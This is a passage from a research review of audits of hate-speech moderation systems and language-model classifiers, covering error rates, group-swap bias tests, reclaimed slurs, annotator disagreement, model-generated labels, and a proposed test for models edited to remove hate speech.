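| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Perspective API | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |

(The 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The paper also gives an accuracy of 70% for that test, which implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.)

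Google's service flagged between 39% and 77% of the acceptable texts, depending on the dataset. Most of the other services flagged too little implicit hate, and Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. The dataset matters about as much as the service. Perspective flagged 3% of the acceptable texts in Civil Comments, which was published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, but 42% of those in HateXplain.

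Some of these errors come from the cut-off score above which a text counts as hateful. Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 62%, but its AUROC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones. A lower cut-off would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones. Customers generally have to choose the cut-off themselves, and Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective offered much guidance on choosing it.

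The services did worst on statements about particular groups. On ToxiGen, Google's false positive rate reached 99%. The dataset had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jews, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. All five services except OpenAI's were also much better at separating hateful from harmless statements about women than about LGBTQIA+ people. The services often missed hate speech against disabled people.

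### Swapping the group named

Comparing error rates between groups can mislead, because the texts about one group may simply be harder to judge. An auditor can avoid this by changing only the name of the group and keeping the rest of the sentence. Hartmann and colleagues did this with 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight", in about 26,000 pairs of template sentences and 9,000 pairs based on real posts. If $s$ is the service's score, the bias is

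$$s(\text{dominant group}) - s(\text{marginalised group}),$$

so a negative value means that the sentence seems more hateful when it names the marginalised group. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06. The difference was positive for some groups. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the version with "white".

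Negative bias was strongest against LGBTQIA+ people, on every service and in both sets of sentences. The average difference was −0.24 for gay people but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, so the word mattered as well as the group. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than their white counterparts. This may be an advantage, or it may mean that the services were trained on too few attacks on Latino people to detect them.

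This test replaces labels with the assumption that both versions deserve the same score. That is reasonable for most harmless sentences, but whether it holds for hateful ones depends on which of the competing definitions of hate speech is used. One of the template pairs matches a call to destroy all women with a call to destroy all men. According to Paschalides and colleagues, the definition behind the dataset *Learning from the Worst* excludes attacks on people merely for being male, white or heterosexual. A system that followed this definition perfectly would look biased in the swap test. Swaps in real posts can also produce nonsense. A post accusing the Muslim world of exploiting Christians became one accusing the Christian world of exploiting Christians.

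### Identity terms, counter-speech and implicit hate

To find which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misclassified texts and measured how the score changed. Names for groups were among the main causes of false positives, and made up 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's. Cheerful words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" contributed to false negatives, so a contemptuous sentence can pass more easily if it sounds friendly.

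Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. The table shows the range across the five services.

| Type of text | Share of the service's errors |
|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | |
| Describes a hateful subject without endorsing it | 9–35% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 6–27% |
| Contains a slur used without hatred | 5–23% |
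| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% |
| Hateful after all, in the researchers' view | 2–13% |
| **Wrongly accepted** | |
| Implicit hate | 19–28% |
| Refers to the target by an unusual name | 8–15% |
| Not hateful after all, in the researchers' view | 7–12% |

These figures are shares of errors, so a rare type of text can have a small share even if a service gets it wrong almost every time. Counter-speech made up only 9% of Perspective's false positives in the sample, but in the older HateCheck test Perspective flagged 84% of the texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Measuring how a system treats counter-speech requires testing it on many examples of it.

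### Seven systems and the same sentences

For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with standard hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They sent the sentences to seven systems, including four general language models, and deliberately gave those models no definition of hate speech. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42.

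Part of this spread comes from differences in the systems' scales. OpenAI's service seems to flag texts above about 0.40, and Mistral's only above about 0.63, so the same score can lead to different decisions. Perspective's scores measured toxicity rather than hate speech. But differences of scale can't explain the most extreme cases. When sentences praised Black people but referred to them with slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14.

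Each of these verdicts fits a recognised way of defining hate speech. The sentences are hateful if the definition depends on the type of word, but not if it depends on an expressed wish to harm or exclude. The definition also matters for sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's score as a false positive because the sentences are positive. But the definition behind *Learning from the Worst* includes support for hateful organisations, which makes OpenAI's score the error.

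The seven systems are now old, and their successors may agree more. The disagreement still matters for removal because switching graders could change an edit's measured success, as retraining Perspective did.

### Audits inherit the dispute

An audit counts a system's answer as wrong when it differs from a reference answer, which comes from people or models that apply some definition. If two groups disagree about 10% of the texts, a system that follows one group's definition perfectly will have a 10% error rate against the other group's labels. The auditor can't distinguish that system from one that makes mistakes on 10% of the texts.

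In the *Lost in Moderation* audit, researchers reread texts on which a moderation service and the dataset disagreed. They sided with the service on up to 13% of its supposed false positives and up to 12% of its supposed false negatives, and were unsure about many more. Even after discussing their rules, they agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.6.

When a language model supplies the reference answers, its mistakes carry over into the audit. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label 16,524 texts as reference answers for testing detectors. As a check, the model also labeled an older dataset that already had human labels. It matched 86.4% of them, and most of the mismatches were texts that people had labeled harmless and the model labeled hateful. About 18% of the texts it labeled hateful were not hateful according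 to the human labels. A detector that agreed perfectly with the human labels would therefore seem to miss about 18% of all hate speech when scored against the model's labels.

The labels were also less reliable for some groups. The model's F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but roughly 0.76 for texts about Black people and for texts about Asian people. An auditor who used such labels to compare groups might attribute differences to the detector that were caused by labelling errors. Becker and colleagues accept these errors because labelling with a model lets them test far more texts than people could label. That is reasonable for comparing detectors overall, but not for comparing how they treat different groups.

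Telling a system which definition to follow doesn't solve the problem. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven systems with and without each dataset's own definition in the prompt. For six systems, adding the definition changed 3% to 28% of answers, depending on the system and dataset. But across all 28 comparisons, it significantly improved agreement with the labels in eight and reduced it in eight. As in the tests by Melis and colleagues, lower agreement may only mean that a system followed the definition better than the annotators had.

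### Reclaimed slurs in three communities

Reclaimed slurs are a particularly hard test because the same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and hostile from another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities to judge posts containing slurs that some people in their own community have reclaimed. Black annotators judged posts with a racial slur, LGBTQIA+ annotators those with an anti-gay slur, and women those with a misogynistic insult. There were 100 posts for each word, mostly from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets.

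The 21 annotators came from professional networks such as Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. For two of the words, six annotators judged each post, and for the third, nine did. They said whether the use was derogatory and what kind of reclamation it could be if the author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author did not.

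The table shows agreement within each community, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

| Question | LGBTQIA+ annotators | Women | Black annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
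| Report it, if a member wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Black annotators may agree about outsiders' posts more often than the alpha of −0.06 suggests, because alpha can be close to zero even when people nearly always give the same answer. For example, if every annotator independently wanted to report 95% of outsiders' posts, any two of them would agree on about 90% of the posts, but alpha would be about 0.

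The disagreement about reclamation is harder to explain away. Even when Chance and colleagues treated the different kinds of reclamation as one, all the annotators for a word agreed on only 11–13% of posts. Their sample is small and made up of people who know the field of AI, and they don't claim it represents the three communities. But it does show that members of a community can disagree widely about the same posts.

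Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity attack score for each post, $s_i$, with the share of annotators who would report it, $h_i$. The average gap over $n$ posts is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i-s_i|.$$

For the racial slur, the gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed that a Black person had written the post and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider had. Perspective never scored a post with this slur below 0.40, so in effect it treated every author as an outsider. The gaps for the anti-gay slur were about the same in both cases (0.31 and 0.30), and those for the misogynistic insult were smaller (0.18 and 0.22).

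Some of the largest gaps involved posts that weren't attacks. In one, the anti-gay slur was British slang for cigarettes. In another, the writer condemned people who use slurs for fun by imitating them. The exact size of the gaps is less certain, since a detector's score isn't a reliable estimate of how many people would report a post. Chance and colleagues had also used Detoxify to select posts that seemed either very toxic or not toxic, so the gaps might differ for ordinary posts.

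### When the affected group is divided

The study supports consulting the group that a slur targets. Without answers from the group's members, the study could not have shown how badly Perspective's scores fit Black authors. But if the members disagree, someone still has to decide whose answers to use.

As in CREHate, a majority vote can depend heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of a community would accept a certain post and 40% would report it, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of voting to report it. On posts that divide the community this way, two such panels would disagree about 43% of the time. A panel of a hundred would nearly always agree with the community's majority, but 40% of the community would still object to its verdict.

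It isn't always clear who belongs to the affected group, either. One trans annotator told the interviewers that the anti-gay slur felt like another group's word because gay men had reclaimed it. Someone recruiting "LGBTQIA+ annotators" would count this person as a member of the group that reclaimed it. Women who discussed the misogynistic insult said that people in several countries outside the United States use it more openly to attack women, so a panel's answers could also depend on where its members grew up.

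Some of the disagreement may come from missing context, which more information would probably help resolve. For example, two annotators read the same post differently because only one of them took it to be about the singer Beyoncé. Whether the author belongs to the group is often the most important missing fact, but annotators who were told this still disagreed widely about what to report. In an interview, one annotator asked whether sparing some readers justifies silencing the people who use the word, and doubted that there was a simple answer. More context wouldn't settle that question, because it concerns how to weigh one group member's interests against another's.

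The division also affects how to read later audits. *Policy Over Purpose* tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective on the same 300 posts and measured their agreement with the majority of the community's annotators. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the racial slur, where almost every system was at or below chance, and highest for the misogynistic insult. The paper suggests that these systems serve Black users worst.

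That may be true, but the annotators agreed least about whether uses of the racial slur were reclaimed (an alpha of −0.03) and most about the misogynistic insult (0.21). If another panel from the same community would often reach a different majority, no system can match the first panel's majority well. The systems' low agreement with the majority on the racial slur could therefore come partly from unstable reference answers. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every hostile one, which is stronger evidence of a fault in the systems. This evidence is limited, though, because WildGuard's makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts.

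*Policy Over Purpose* also tested Google's ShieldGemma with an added rule that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The paper attributes the improvement to a looser standard overall, since the system also became more lenient toward derogatory uses. But the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the rule helped the system distinguish the two slightly better.

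### A test for an edited model

The same methods can test a model after someone claims to have removed hate speech from it. The tests should concentrate on harmless texts that contain hateful words or ideas, because an edit is most likely to damage the model's handling of those. Each harmless text should have a hateful counterpart that differs from it as little as possible, as in HateCheck.

| Kind of text | Harmless version | Hateful counterpart | Task for the edited model |
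|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | A reply repeats the claim that immigrants are vermin and rejects it | A reply repeats the claim and agrees | Strengthen the rebuttal without losing track of what it rebuts |
| Quotation | A court report quotes a threat against a mosque | A post makes the threat | Summarise the report, including who made the threat and against whom |
| In-group use | A gay man greets his friends with a reclaimed slur | A stranger shouts it at them | Explain the tone of the greeting |
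| Report of abuse | An employee describes a colleague's racist insults | The colleague sends the insults | Draft a complaint that keeps the relevant facts |

The tester gives both the original and the edited model the harmless versions with these tasks, and the hateful versions as texts to continue. The harmless versions measure damage, which is the share of tasks that the original model did correctly and the edited model gets wrong:

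$$\text{damage}=P(\text{edited model fails}\mid\text{original model succeeds}).$$

The hateful versions measure how much hate speech remains after the edit, as the share of these versions that the edited model continues in a hateful way. Both this share and the damage rate are necessary, because a model that produces only gibberish would have no hate speech left, and an unedited model would show no damage. With 200 tasks of each kind, a damage rate of 10% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

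The tester should then repeat the tasks, naming different groups, because an edit may damage reports about antisemitism more than reports about sexism. A second model, edited in the same way but with randomly shuffled labels, would show how much damage comes from editing itself. The texts should be new, since HateCheck may have been in the model's training data.

People from several groups should judge the outputs, and the tester should keep each person's answers. The main result can come from outputs that nearly everyone judges alike. The tester should also keep the disputed outputs and report their results separately for each group, because those results show whose definition of hate speech the edit followed. A language model could do some of the judging if the tester first compared its judgments with those of human judges for every group named in the texts.

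For in-group uses of a slur, the text has to state who is speaking, or the edited model can't distinguish them from other uses. The task should be to explain or translate the slur, not to use it, because a model doesn't belong to any of the communities that have reclaimed these words. Even people who accept a slur from one another may not want to hear it from a chatbot.

A model can fail these tasks because an erasure method worked as intended. The two versions of each text differ mainly in whether they are hateful, and methods such as REPO try to make the model represent hateful and harmless texts in the same way. If such a method succeeds completely, the model may no longer distinguish a threat from a court report that quotes it. A developer who wants the model to help with the complaint about racist insults has to let it keep recognising hate speech and change only what it writes.
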